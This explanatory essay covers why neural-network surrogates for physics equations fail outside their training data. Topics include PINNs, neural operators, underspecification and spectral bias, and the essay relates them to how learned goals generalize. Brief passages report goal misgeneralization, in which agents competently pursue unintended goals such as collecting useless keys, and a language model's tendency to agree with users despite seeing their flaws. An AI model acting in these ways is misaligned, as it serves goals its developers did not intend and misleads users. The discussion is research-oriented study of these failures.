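# What extrapolation failures of neural networks in physics reveal about how learned goals generalize

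## What are neural surrogates and learned goals, and what does extrapolation mean for each?

A neural surrogate is a neural network trained to replace or speed up a physics simulation. Engineers and scientists use surrogates to predict the flow of air over a wing, the spread of heat through a machine part or the coming week's weather, usually with a small fraction of the computation a conventional simulation needs. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. These examples cover only some conditions, and the training distribution describes which conditions appear and how often. A surrogate that is accurate within this distribution can be badly wrong outside it.

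AI systems that act, rather than predict temperatures, raise the same problem. Developers train a system to follow instructions or win a game, see it behave well, and then release it into situations that were not in its training. Researchers can usually check a surrogate in a new situation by calculating the correct answer, but for systems that act there is often no correct answer to compare against. Researchers do not yet know whether findings about surrogates help predict what these other systems will do.

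### Heat along a rod

Physical laws usually take the form of partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate a quantity's rates of change in space and time. A thin metal rod gives a simple case. If u(x, t) is the temperature at position x and time t, the heat equation is

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

The left side is the rate at which the temperature at a point rises. The second derivative on the right measures how far that temperature is below the average of its immediate surroundings. The thermal diffusivity, α, is a property of the metal. A point colder than its neighbours therefore warms and a hotter one cools, which evens out the temperature over time.

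To determine the temperature, the equation needs an initial condition (the temperature along the rod at the start) and boundary conditions (what happens at the two ends, which might sit in ice at 0 degrees). Together these leave exactly one solution. For a rod of length 1 with both ends at zero and a starting temperature of sin(πx), the solution is e^(−απ²t) sin(πx), an arch that keeps its shape as it shrinks. Most PDEs have no such formula. A conventional solver divides the rod into short segments and time into short steps, then calculates the temperature one step at a time. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer, which is a problem when a designer needs thousands of solutions.

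### Two kinds of surrogate

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) represents one solution of one PDE. Its inputs are x and t, and its output is the temperature there. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, introduced the method. It relies on the fact that software can differentiate a network exactly with respect to its inputs. For any candidate network û, one can therefore compute the residual, the amount by which a proposed solution violates the governing equation at a point. For the rod this is r = ∂û/∂t − α ∂²û/∂x². Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

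loss = (1/N₁) Σ |û(xᵢ, tᵢ) − uᵢ|² + (1/N₂) Σ |r(xⱼ, tⱼ)|²

The first sum, the data term, compares the network's output with N₁ known temperatures uᵢ, typically from the start of the process and the ends of the rod. The second is the average squared residual at N₂ sampled points in the interior, where the temperature doesn't need to be known. Raissi and his co-authors tried the method on Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid motion in which steep fronts form. With 100 data points and 10,000 residual points, the network came within about 0.07 percent of the exact solution. All of those points lay between times 0 and 1, so the loss does not depend on the network's output at time 2, even though the equation still holds there.

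A PINN has to be retrained for each new starting temperature. A neural operator avoids this by learning to map input functions, such as initial states, to solution functions. It trains on many pairs of inputs and solutions, usually from a conventional solver, and then computes the solution for a new input in a single pass. *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki et al., 2020) reported that its operator took 0.005 seconds on a fluid-flow problem that took a conventional solver 2.2 seconds.

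The Fourier neural operator (FNO) takes the input function's values on a regular grid, passes them through several Fourier layers and returns the solution's values on a grid. Each layer splits its input into waves of different frequencies, multiplies the low-frequency waves by learned weights, discards the rest and converts the result back to values on the grid. It then adds a copy of its input, transformed point by point, and applies a nonlinear function. This copy can preserve fine detail that the Fourier step discards.

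The other widely used design is the deep operator network, or DeepONet, introduced in *DeepONet* (2019). A branch net receives the input function's values at a fixed set of sensor positions, and a trunk net receives the location at which the user wants the solution. The branch net returns p numbers, b₁ to bₚ, the trunk net returns another p, t₁ to tₚ, and the prediction is b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + bₚtₚ. For the rod, the branch net would receive the starting temperature at perhaps 100 positions, and the trunk net a single pair (x, t). In effect, the trunk net supplies a set of building-block functions and the branch net supplies the amount of each. The design draws on a theorem that networks of this general form can approximate any continuous operator. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that they will work on new inputs.

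### Ways of leaving the training distribution

Interpolation is prediction inside the region that the training data cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators* (Rowan, 2026) defines this region as the smallest convex region (one with no dents or holes) that contains a chosen high percentage of the training inputs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) is a broader term for any condition that differs from the training distribution, whether in the input values, their combinations or the rules that link input to output.

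Rowan also notes that machine learning researchers and engineers mean different things by "generalize", which causes confusion. In most machine learning research, a model generalizes if it does well on new examples statistically similar to its training examples. Engineers expect more. For example, they measure a metal's stiffness on a small test piece and then use the number for a structure of quite different shape, regardless of which test piece it came from.

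For surrogates, five kinds of shift matter most, and the rod can illustrate all of them:

- Later times. A PINN trained on the first half-second of cooling has to predict the next half-second. Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, define extrapolation in just this way, as any time after the end of the training window.
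- New parameters. The training rods all had low diffusivity, and the new one is of a metal that conducts heat much faster.
- New boundary conditions. The training rods had their ends in ice, and the new one has insulated ends. The equation inside the rod is the same, but now the heat never leaves and the rod settles at a uniform temperature above zero.
- Finer grids. The surrogate trained on temperatures at 64 positions and now has to supply 256.
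- Long rollouts. A network that predicts one short step ahead runs repeatedly on its own output. Each small error becomes part of the next input, so the inputs can drift out of the training distribution even if the first one lay well inside it. A PINN asked for a late time involves no such feedback, since it goes to that time directly.

Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, tests the last four of these and small disturbances of the input. The main measure is a degradation factor, a model's worst error under the shift divided by its ordinary test error. A model with a larger factor can still be more accurate. For example, a model whose error rises from 1 to 10 percent has a factor of 10, but it remains far more accurate than one whose error rises from 20 to 40 percent, a factor of 2. Shikhman therefore also reports the baseline errors.

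Moving to a finer grid is the distribution shift that is easiest to overlook. An FNO's learned weights apply to frequencies rather than grid points, so the same network can run at any resolution, but this doesn't show that its output will be right. Li and colleagues trained one on a 64 × 64 grid, evaluated it at 256 × 256 and presented the result as a success. However, a grid can only represent waves up to half its sampling rate, so a finer grid introduces frequencies that the training data could not contain. Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) therefore treat a change of resolution as an OOD problem in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*. In their tests, FNOs were unreliable at resolutions absent from training.

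### Why the data do not settle the answer

Suppose the training data are four points at which output equals input: 0, 1, 2 and 3. The function f(x) = x fits them perfectly. So does every function of the form

f(x) = x + c·x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)

because the added term is zero at all four points, whatever the value of c. Elsewhere the functions part company.

| c | Error on the four points | Value at x = 1.5 | Value at x = 5 | Value at x = 10 |
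|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.500 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1.506 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| −0.05 | 0 | 1.472 | −1 | −242 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.063 | 125 | 5,050 |

At x = 5 the added term equals 120c. With c = 0.01, the curve differs from the straight line by about 0.006 in the middle of the data, small enough to be hidden by measurement noise, and by 1.2 at x = 5. A fifth data point, with value 4 at x = 4, would force c to be zero, but a new family of curves with the added term d·x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4) would still fit all five points, and at x = 5 that term equals 120d. More data of the same kind narrow the gaps between the points but don't determine the function beyond them any better than before.

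This is called underspecification. Several solutions fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere, so the choice among them depends entirely on the learning method's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over the others. A preference for the simplest polynomial selects c = 0 and predicts 5. That prediction is correct only if the true relation is a straight line, and the four points give no evidence either way. In a neural network, the bias comes from the architecture, the training procedure and the random starting weights. One much-studied example is spectral bias, the tendency to fit slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones.

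The problem extends beyond toy functions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records while changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. The resulting networks scored about equally on held-out data from the training distribution but diverged on tests designed to probe particular behaviours. This divergence means that the training data did not determine which behaviour the networks learned. If the data had pushed every network toward the same error, they should all have made it. In Rowan's small demonstration, ten networks with different starting weights likewise matched noiseless data inside the training region and tended to disagree outside it.

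Subedi and Tewari (2026) prove in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* that, without further assumptions, training on a coarse grid cannot guarantee accurate predictions on a finer one. They construct a family of simple linear operators whose outputs agree at every point of a coarse grid but differ in between. One training example is enough to learn the coarse-grid values perfectly. But on a grid m times finer, no learning method can guarantee an average squared error below (a²/4)(1 − 1/m), even with unlimited training examples, where a is the smallest magnitude the input function takes. If there is a limit on how fast the true and predicted outputs can vary from place to place, the error between grid points is limited too. Temperatures in a cooling rod do vary smoothly, so there is a good physical reason for this bias. But smoothness helps only near the data. Subedi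 and Tewari note that observations on the interval from 0 to 1 give no reasonable basis for predictions between 5 and 6.

### Learned goals and propensities

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. They try actions and receive a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A learned goal is the outcome that a trained system's behaviour consistently brings about, whatever happens inside the system. This outcome may differ from the one its designers intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses a narrower notion, the internally represented goal, for systems that choose actions by predicting whether those actions will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

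A propensity, unlike a capability, is a model's tendency to act in a certain way when it could act otherwise. For example, a language model may be able to point out the flaw in a user's argument but still tend to agree with the user, and a test of its reasoning would not reveal that tendency.

Systems of this kind can fail in new situations by losing competence, as when a game-playing agent bumps into walls and achieves nothing. Ngo and colleagues call this capability misgeneralization. In goal misgeneralization, a system whose behaviour looked right in training competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. Their example is an experiment in which agents were rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so another key was always useful. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agents skilfully went on collecting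 keys they had no use for. Similarly, an agent in the video game CoinRun still ran to the end of each level after researchers had moved the coin it was supposed to reach.

The goals "open boxes" and "collect keys" are related in roughly the same way as two of the functions in the table. They lead to nearly the same behaviour in the situations covered by training, but to different behaviour once keys outnumber boxes. In this game, the ratio of keys to boxes is a natural measure of distance from training. There is no agreed measure for a language model talking with the public, and "extrapolation" means only that the situation differs from the training distribution in some way that matters.

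The two failures also need different remedies. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a separate learned model of reward. A better world model would make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the agent would also become better at achieving the wrong goal.

### What physics offers as a test case

A researcher testing a surrogate can change the metal, the boundary conditions or the time, run a conventional solver, and measure the surrogate's error at every point. Rowan makes this kind of comparison with a numerical solution in place of a real physical system. The solver has small errors and the heat equation idealizes a real rod, but neither matters much when the aim is to learn how a network departs from a known target. The residual can be computed without the solver.

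There is reason to expect some of what researchers learn this way to apply to goals, because both kinds of system are neural networks fitted by gradient-based training to limited experience, which can leave several solutions open. This is an inference across fields, and it needs testing on systems that pursue goals. A surrogate does not choose between goals, so most of its failures resemble lost competence. The closest analogue to goal misgeneralization might be a network that was trained only on copper rods and, when given a steel one, predicts a smooth and physically sensible cooling curve for copper. Anyone who knows steel's diffusivity can detect that error by computing the residual of the heat equation, but there is no comparable equation for what an AI system should do in a situation its designers never considered.

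## What does a neural network output where it has no training data?

A network trained on y = x² for inputs between −1 and 1 still returns a number at x = 3, where the true value is 9. The training data do not determine that number, so it depends on the network's inductive bias. Some networks continue in a straight line from the edge of the data, which here gives about 5. Others drift towards the constant that best fits the training data, which here is 1/3. There is good evidence for both patterns, but it comes from different kinds of network and different kinds of unfamiliar input.

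### Straight-line continuation

A feedforward network passes its input through successive layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the only input is x, a first-layer unit computes max(0, wx + b), whose graph is two straight pieces that meet at x = −b/w. Adding up many such units gives a chain of straight segments, and training places the joints so that the chain follows the curve in the data. Because the number of joints is finite, the output is a straight line beyond the last joint on either side.

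This leaves open how far away the last joint is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the output straightens soon after the data end. Their proof uses an idealization called the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. Let v be a direction from the origin and tv a point some way along it. For a two-layer ReLU network f, they proved that

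[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β as t → ∞

The left side is the average slope over a further step h, and β is a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The difference between the two shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with ordinary finite networks, the researchers fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, and the lines always accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings they did extrapolate |x₁| + |x₂| + …, which has kinks but is linear along every ray from the origin. The theorem applies to distant points, and Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, reports that in the same idealized regime extrapolation to a point close to the origin is quadratic.

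A ReLU network can extrapolate badly even when the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that the network converges to a linear target, given enough data, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin, as a cube centred there does. Errors were much larger when one input variable was always positive in training or never changed. Linear regression has a single slope for each variable, so it can learn that slope from positive values alone. A ReLU network can have a different slope on each side of zero, and positive values don't determine the slope for negative ones. Correlations in the data can also leave some directions uncovered, as when a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts.

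A network can extrapolate perfectly if it can represent the target function exactly and the training data rule out every other function it can represent. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with |x|, which a ReLU network extrapolates with almost no error if its training range includes the kink at zero. A ReLU network could also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three of them would not reveal the other forty-seven.

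The same reasoning accounts for the success of graph networks, which operate on nodes joined by edges. They contain ordinary feedforward networks, yet some of them work on graphs much larger than those in training. Finding shortest routes is a good example. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeats one update at every node u:

new d(u) = minimum over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)]

Here d is the shortest distance found so far from the starting node, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge. If a graph network takes a minimum over neighbours, its design already includes the nonlinear part of this update. The feedforward part then only has to add two numbers, a linear task that it can extrapolate. The more common design takes a sum over neighbours, so the feedforward part has to approximate the minimum and succeeds only near the training data. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the choice between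 minimum and sum mattered far more on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths than on familiar ones.

They also improved predictions for bodies moving under gravity by changing the input. For each pair of bodies, they supplied one body's mass times its displacement from the other, divided by the cube of the distance between them. This adds no information, because the network already received masses and positions, but it makes the remaining task linear.

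Xu and colleagues proved their explanation only for the simpler problem of finding the largest number of edges at any node. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025), Nerem, Chen and colleagues proved a version for shortest paths. They trained networks that take a minimum, with a penalty on non-zero weights. Any such network that comes close enough to the lowest possible loss on a small, carefully chosen set of graphs must carry out Bellman-Ford almost exactly, so it works on graphs of any size. As with symmetries and other built-in structure, the designer has to know in advance that the minimum is the right operation.

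### Reversion to the best constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe a quite different pattern in networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers. As inputs become less familiar, predictions become more alike and approach what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the single output c that minimizes the average training loss

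(1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

where the yᵢ are the correct answers and L is the loss. If L is squared error, c is the mean of the answers. For x² with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, that mean is 1/3. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

They trained networks on eight datasets, including photographs of objects and faces, images of skin lesions and Amazon reviews, using three loss functions and both convolutional and transformer architectures. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy or blurred photographs, sketches of the same objects and reviews by different users. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' predictions generally were to the optimal constant. Some networks predicted a spread as well as a value,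 and the spread grew as inputs became less familiar, as it should if the best constant guess is uncertain, so the outputs were not merely shrinking towards zero.

The researchers traced the drift to the network's features, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond strongly to features in only a few directions, and the features of familiar inputs lie mostly along these directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs align with them less, so multiplying by the weights produces smaller numbers, and the effect builds up from layer to layer. By the final layers, the input has little influence and the output comes mostly from the bias terms. When the researchers set all the features at a late layer to zero, the network's output was close to the optimal constant. They observed this on small image datasets, and found that features shrink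 in a similar way in a larger network trained on ImageNet. Their theoretical analysis covers only simplified ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes, and the bias matches the optimal constant only if the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes have a typical mix of labels.

Some unfamiliar inputs do not move the output toward the constant. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to make a classifier fail, produced larger features than ordinary images and moved the output away from it. A network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces reverted toward the constant when the researchers blurred the photographs, but predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy photographs were unfamiliar as images but exaggerated a cue that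 had worked in training. This resembles goal misgeneralization more than either standard pattern does, because the agents that kept collecting keys they could not use were also responding strongly to a cue that had worked in training.

Reverting to a constant can be useful if the constant is a safe choice. Kang and colleagues used a task with ten image classes, where a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and declining to answer earned 0. They trained one network to predict the points for each option, and the program chose the option with the highest prediction. The average score for naming any one class is (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5, so the optimal constant prediction favours declining. As the images became noisier, the program declined more often. A standard classifier trained only to name the correct class almost never declined, because declining was never the correct answer in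 its training. On four datasets, the two methods scored about the same on familiar images, but predicting points did increasingly better than standard classification on unfamiliar ones.

Language models show a related effect, but with a different fallback. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on trivia questions. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's answers came to resemble the ones it had learned for training questions it could not already answer. When the researchers labeled those training questions with the correct answers, the model gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they used the label "I don't know" instead, the model gave that reply more often as the questions became less familiar. A third version was trained with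 the same number of "I don't know" labels assigned at random, and it gave that reply about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. All three versions started from the same pretrained model, so they differed much more in propensity than in knowledge. This is direct evidence that a fairly small part of training can determine how a model tends to behave in unfamiliar situations.

### Which pattern to expect

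At x = 1 the curve x² has height 1 and slope 2, so a network that continues along the tangent there returns 2x − 1. Its error is (x − 1)², which is 4 at x = 3 and keeps growing as x increases.

| x | True value | Straight line | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 0.33 |

Outside its training data, a small ReLU network with one input is more likely to follow the straight line than the constant. The reversion hypothesis is about high-dimensional inputs, so the constant here only illustrates what reversion would mean.

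Rocha and colleagues measured this case on a wider range, training networks on x² from −3 to 3. The ReLU network continued roughly along the tangent. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, also grew in a straight line on both sides. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. A network of sigmoid units levelled off, because each unit approaches a fixed value for large positive or negative inputs. It levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, though the mean of x² over the training range is 3. A flat prediction therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has reverted to the best constant.

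Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two accounts by limiting each to its own setting. Straight-line growth needs an output with no upper limit and no normalization inside the network. A classifier outputs probabilities, which cannot exceed one. Many modern networks also include layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to have mean zero and a standard deviation of one. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved for infinitely wide networks that one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within fixed limits, however distant the input. Without it, some training sets lead to unlimited growth. They also trained finite networks to predict a property of smaller proteins' structures and tested them on larger proteins. Networks with layer normalization explained about 50 percent of the variation for the larger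 proteins, and those without it 31 percent, although the two kinds were almost equally accurate on smaller proteins. Predictions kept within limits can still be wrong, as when the true relation was a straight line and the normalized networks levelled off.

The results also concern different ways of moving away from the data. Xu and colleagues follow a ray, so the input keeps its direction and grows in size. Kang and colleagues limit the size of the input in their theory, where the output depends on whether the features point in directions that the weights respond to. Both results can hold for the same network. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies f(kx) = k f(x) for any positive number k, so its output is exactly linear along every ray. Its slope can be steep along rays that resemble the training data and almost zero along others.

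From this we can roughly predict how surrogates will extrapolate. A PINN for a cooling rod has two inputs and an output with no fixed limits, so well outside the training range it should continue in a straight line or level off, depending on its activation function. A neural operator that takes hundreds of grid values as input is harder to predict. Forecasting models that blend several possible outcomes also output something like an average, but they can do so even on inputs similar to their training data.

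### Periodic functions

Neither a straight line nor a constant can continue a wave. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that every ReLU network of fixed size becomes linear far from the origin and that every network of tanh units, which flatten out much as sigmoids do, approaches a constant. In their experiments both kinds fitted a sine wave on the training range and lost it outside. They proposed a new activation function, Snake, which adds a ripple to a straight line:

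x + (1/a) sin²(ax)

In the Snake activation function, the number a sets the ripple's frequency. A Snake network continued the sine wave at the right frequency but with a slightly wrong height. A wide enough Snake network can provably represent any well-behaved periodic function over all inputs.

As with DeepONet's theorem, training may still fail to find suitable weights. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that in repeated experiments Snake networks often learned too high a frequency. When the parameter *a* was also trainable, the networks failed even to learn the Snake function itself.

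Changing the input can work much better. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a tanh network on sin x between −π and π and tested it from π to 3π. Its average error there was 156 percent of the average size of the true values. With sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the same network had an error of 0.3 percent, though the two versions were equally accurate on the training range. The new inputs place every x on a circle that the training data already cover, so the test no longer requires extrapolation.

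The training data could not have shown that this was the right choice of input. Between −π and π, the polynomial made of the first five terms of the Taylor series for sin x differs from the sine by at most about 1 percent, and outside this range it shoots off towards infinity. Aguilar and colleagues give a general limit for such cases. Suppose two candidate laws differ by a typical amount ε within the training range, and each of n measurements has random noise of typical size σ. No method that uses only those measurements can identify the true law, whichever of the two it is, with a probability above

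Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 measurements and a difference one-twentieth the size of the noise, the limit is about 60 percent, not much better than tossing a coin. Cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out data from the same range, has the same limit.

### Why physical laws extrapolate

Physical laws often hold far beyond the conditions in which people discovered them. An ideal spring, in suitable units, obeys y″ = −y, where y is the displacement and y″ is the acceleration, and this equation is the same after a thousand swings as after one. A solver can therefore start from a known state and keep applying the equation, while a network that maps time directly to position can only extend the curve it learned on the training interval.

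In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) try to explain the difference between physical equations and neural networks by the kinds of behaviour that their formulas can produce. They note that once space is divided into a grid, the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, involve nothing more complicated than products of two quantities. Yet these equations cover both smooth and turbulent flow, whereas a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence badly. A neural network is built from many copies of one simple function, and in their view it lacks "structural variability". They also prove that the outputs of tanh and sigmoid networks with one input approach a constant exponentially fast outside the training range.

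To test the idea, they combined sigmoid networks of different depths into one model. Its mean squared error beyond the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic. On tanh, a function that levels off, the error rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076. On electricity data, the gain was 23 percent for the shortest forecasts and about 1 percent for the longest. The smaller gain at long range is expected from their own theorem, because a sum of networks that each approach a constant also approaches a constant. Their general proof that low variability prevents extrapolation does not cover tanh networks, because it requires all of a model's parts to satisfy one fixed linear differential equation, and tanh units satisfy no such equation. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports a similar benefit from mixing activation functions within one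 network, both on polynomials and on simulated objects that fall or collide.

Phase transitions, in which a system's behaviour changes sharply at a critical point, are a harder test. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained models on one side of five such transitions and tested them on the other. In a simple theory of magnets, for example, a graph of energy against magnetization has one valley above the critical temperature and two below it. Polynomial regression recovered the second valley from data above the critical temperature, and so did kernel methods, which fit smooth curves by comparing new inputs with known ones. Feedforward networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but missed the second valley, and neither a physics-informed version nor versions with wave-shaped units recovered the unseen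 phases. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the way standard units continue in a straight or flat line beyond the training data.

The polynomials had an advantage in the magnet example because the true energy is a polynomial of degree four in the magnetization. In the other systems a polynomial is only an approximation, but it still captured the main change. The networks did best on a layer of fluid heated from below, where a feedforward network predicted the temperature more accurately than any other method. When the heating is weak, the fluid doesn't move and its temperature falls linearly with height, which linear extrapolation can match.

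## Does a preference for smooth functions explain why physics-informed networks fail at later times?

In experiments by Fesser and colleagues, a PINN trained on Burgers' equation between times 0 and 0.5 had an average error of 0.3 percent in that window and 53 percent between times 0.5 and 1. Most of the evidence is against spectral bias, the tendency of networks to favour slowly varying patterns, as the cause of such failures. Spectral bias is real and fairly well understood, and several researchers had suspected that it makes networks continue the solution too smoothly beyond the training window and lose its fine detail.

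### Low frequencies first

Any reasonably well-behaved function on an interval is a sum of waves. A wave's frequency, k, is the number of full cycles it makes across the interval, and its amplitude is its height. The function's spectrum is the list of amplitudes at all frequencies. A gentle arch consists mostly of low frequencies, while a sharp front needs many high ones.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, built a target from ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points and calculated the spectrum of its output during training. The network matched the slowest wave first and the fastest last. In a second run, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Fitting the fastest wave would now have reduced the loss most, but the order stayed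 the same.

Slightly changing the weights of trained networks in random directions degraded the high-frequency part of the output much sooner than the low-frequency part, which suggests that only finely tuned weights produce rapid waves.

The bias can be useful. When the researchers added rapidly varying noise to the labels of handwritten digits, the network fitted the true labels within about 200 training steps and the noise only later. Its error on clean labels was lowest at about step 200.

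### Why high frequencies take longer

The usual explanation relies on the neural tangent kernel, the same idealization of very wide networks that gives the straight-line theorem for ReLU networks. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how far the output at x moves when a training step corrects the output at x′. Let e(x) be the current error at x and τ the training time. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, review the theory, in which the error changes at the rate

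de(x)/dτ = −Σ K(x, xᵢ) e(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training points. In common networks, a correction at one point also moves the output at nearby points. If the error is a slow wave, those neighbours need to move in the same direction, so the corrections reinforce one another. If it is a rapid wave, many neighbours need to move in the opposite direction, and the corrections largely cancel.

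For a pure wave of frequency k, the whole sum reduces to multiplication by one number, the eigenvalue λₖ, and the error shrinks exponentially:

eₖ(τ) = eₖ(0) exp(−λₖτ)

Cutting the error to 1 percent of its starting value therefore takes a time of ln(100)/λₖ. According to Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, λₖ falls roughly as 1/k² for smooth activation functions, so the training time grows as k². Training for four times as long only doubles the highest frequency the network can fit. If 1,000 steps are enough for k = 1, then k = 10 takes about 100,000 steps and k = 100 about ten million.

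Duraisamy tested this on a sum of four waves of equal amplitude, with frequencies k = 1, 3, 7 and 15. In a four-layer tanh network, the eigenvalues fell as k to the power −2.01, almost exactly as predicted. The k = 15 wave took 158 times as many iterations as the k = 1 wave, whereas an exact 1/k² rule gives 15², or 225. Some discrepancy is expected because the theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, which is strictly true only for infinitely wide networks. The measured ratio corresponds to an exponent of about 1.87, so a wave with ten times the frequency would need about 74 times as much training. At that rate, training would still be very slow for problems such as turbulence, where the frequencies can differ by a factor of 10,000.

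The strength of the bias depends on the network's design. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, fitted sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x with three kinds of network. The ReLU and tanh networks learned the low-frequency waves first. The third kind, built from "hat" units whose output rises and falls in a small triangle and is zero everywhere else, showed no such order.

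A PINN's loss also affects how quickly the network learns different frequencies. Differentiating a wave twice multiplies its amplitude by the square of its frequency (and a constant), so the residual of the heat equation, which contains a second derivative, gives extra weight to high-frequency errors. Xu, Zhang and Cai note that derivatives in the loss can speed up the learning of high frequencies but can also make training unstable. PINNs generally still learn low frequencies first.

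### Testing the explanation at later times

All of this concerns how quickly a network fits its training data, but the explanation for failures at later times applies it to a region with no training data. If the explanation is right, most of the error at later times should be in the high frequencies. Networks should fail on solutions rich in high frequencies and not on others, and making those frequencies easier to learn should reduce the error.

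Fesser and colleagues first trained networks on four equations over times 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. Two were diffusion equations with an added source that makes the solution keep its shape as it fades; for one of them, the solution is e^(−t) sin(πx). The other two were Burgers' equation and the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes a mixture separating into two phases with thin boundaries between them.

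The networks fitted all four solutions almost perfectly within the training window. At time 1, the prediction for the more complicated diffusion problem was still very close to the true solution, while the errors for Burgers' equation and the Allen–Cahn equation had become large. Once a network fitted the window well, more layers, units, sample points or training made no difference to its later errors.

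The success on diffusion was over a short period, between times 0.5 and 1, in which the factor e^(−t) falls from 0.61 to 0.37. Even the tangent line at time 0.5 would reach 0.30 by time 1. The relative error grew roughly exponentially after time 0.5 for all four equations, although it remained much smaller for diffusion.

The researchers split the errors at time 0.99 by frequency and found that most of the error was in the low frequencies, partly because the low-frequency waves were larger to begin with. Even so, the networks got the broad shape of the solution wrong as well as the fine detail.

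High frequencies alone did little to harm extrapolation. PINNs extrapolated well on diffusion problems constructed so that their solutions were sums of up to 20 sine waves, all fading at the same rate, if the network was large enough. Extrapolation was still nearly perfect in one version where the highest frequencies were similar to those in the Allen–Cahn solution.

Making high frequencies easier to learn did not help either. Fourier features, a standard way to do this, replace the input with sines and cosines of it at many randomly chosen frequencies. On Burgers' equation, the average relative error at later times was 0.53 without Fourier features and between 0.54 and 0.80 with them, depending on the range of frequencies. In the experiment by Aguilar and colleagues, replacing x with sin x and cos x allowed a network to continue a sine wave, but those inputs had exactly the right period.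 Random frequencies contain no such information about how the solution will develop.

### Spectra that shift over time

The two pairs of equations differed in how their spectra changed. In the diffusion problems, every wave fades at the same rate, so each wave's share of the total amplitude stays constant. In the other two, the shares change; for example, high frequencies make up more of the total as a Burgers wave steepens into a front.

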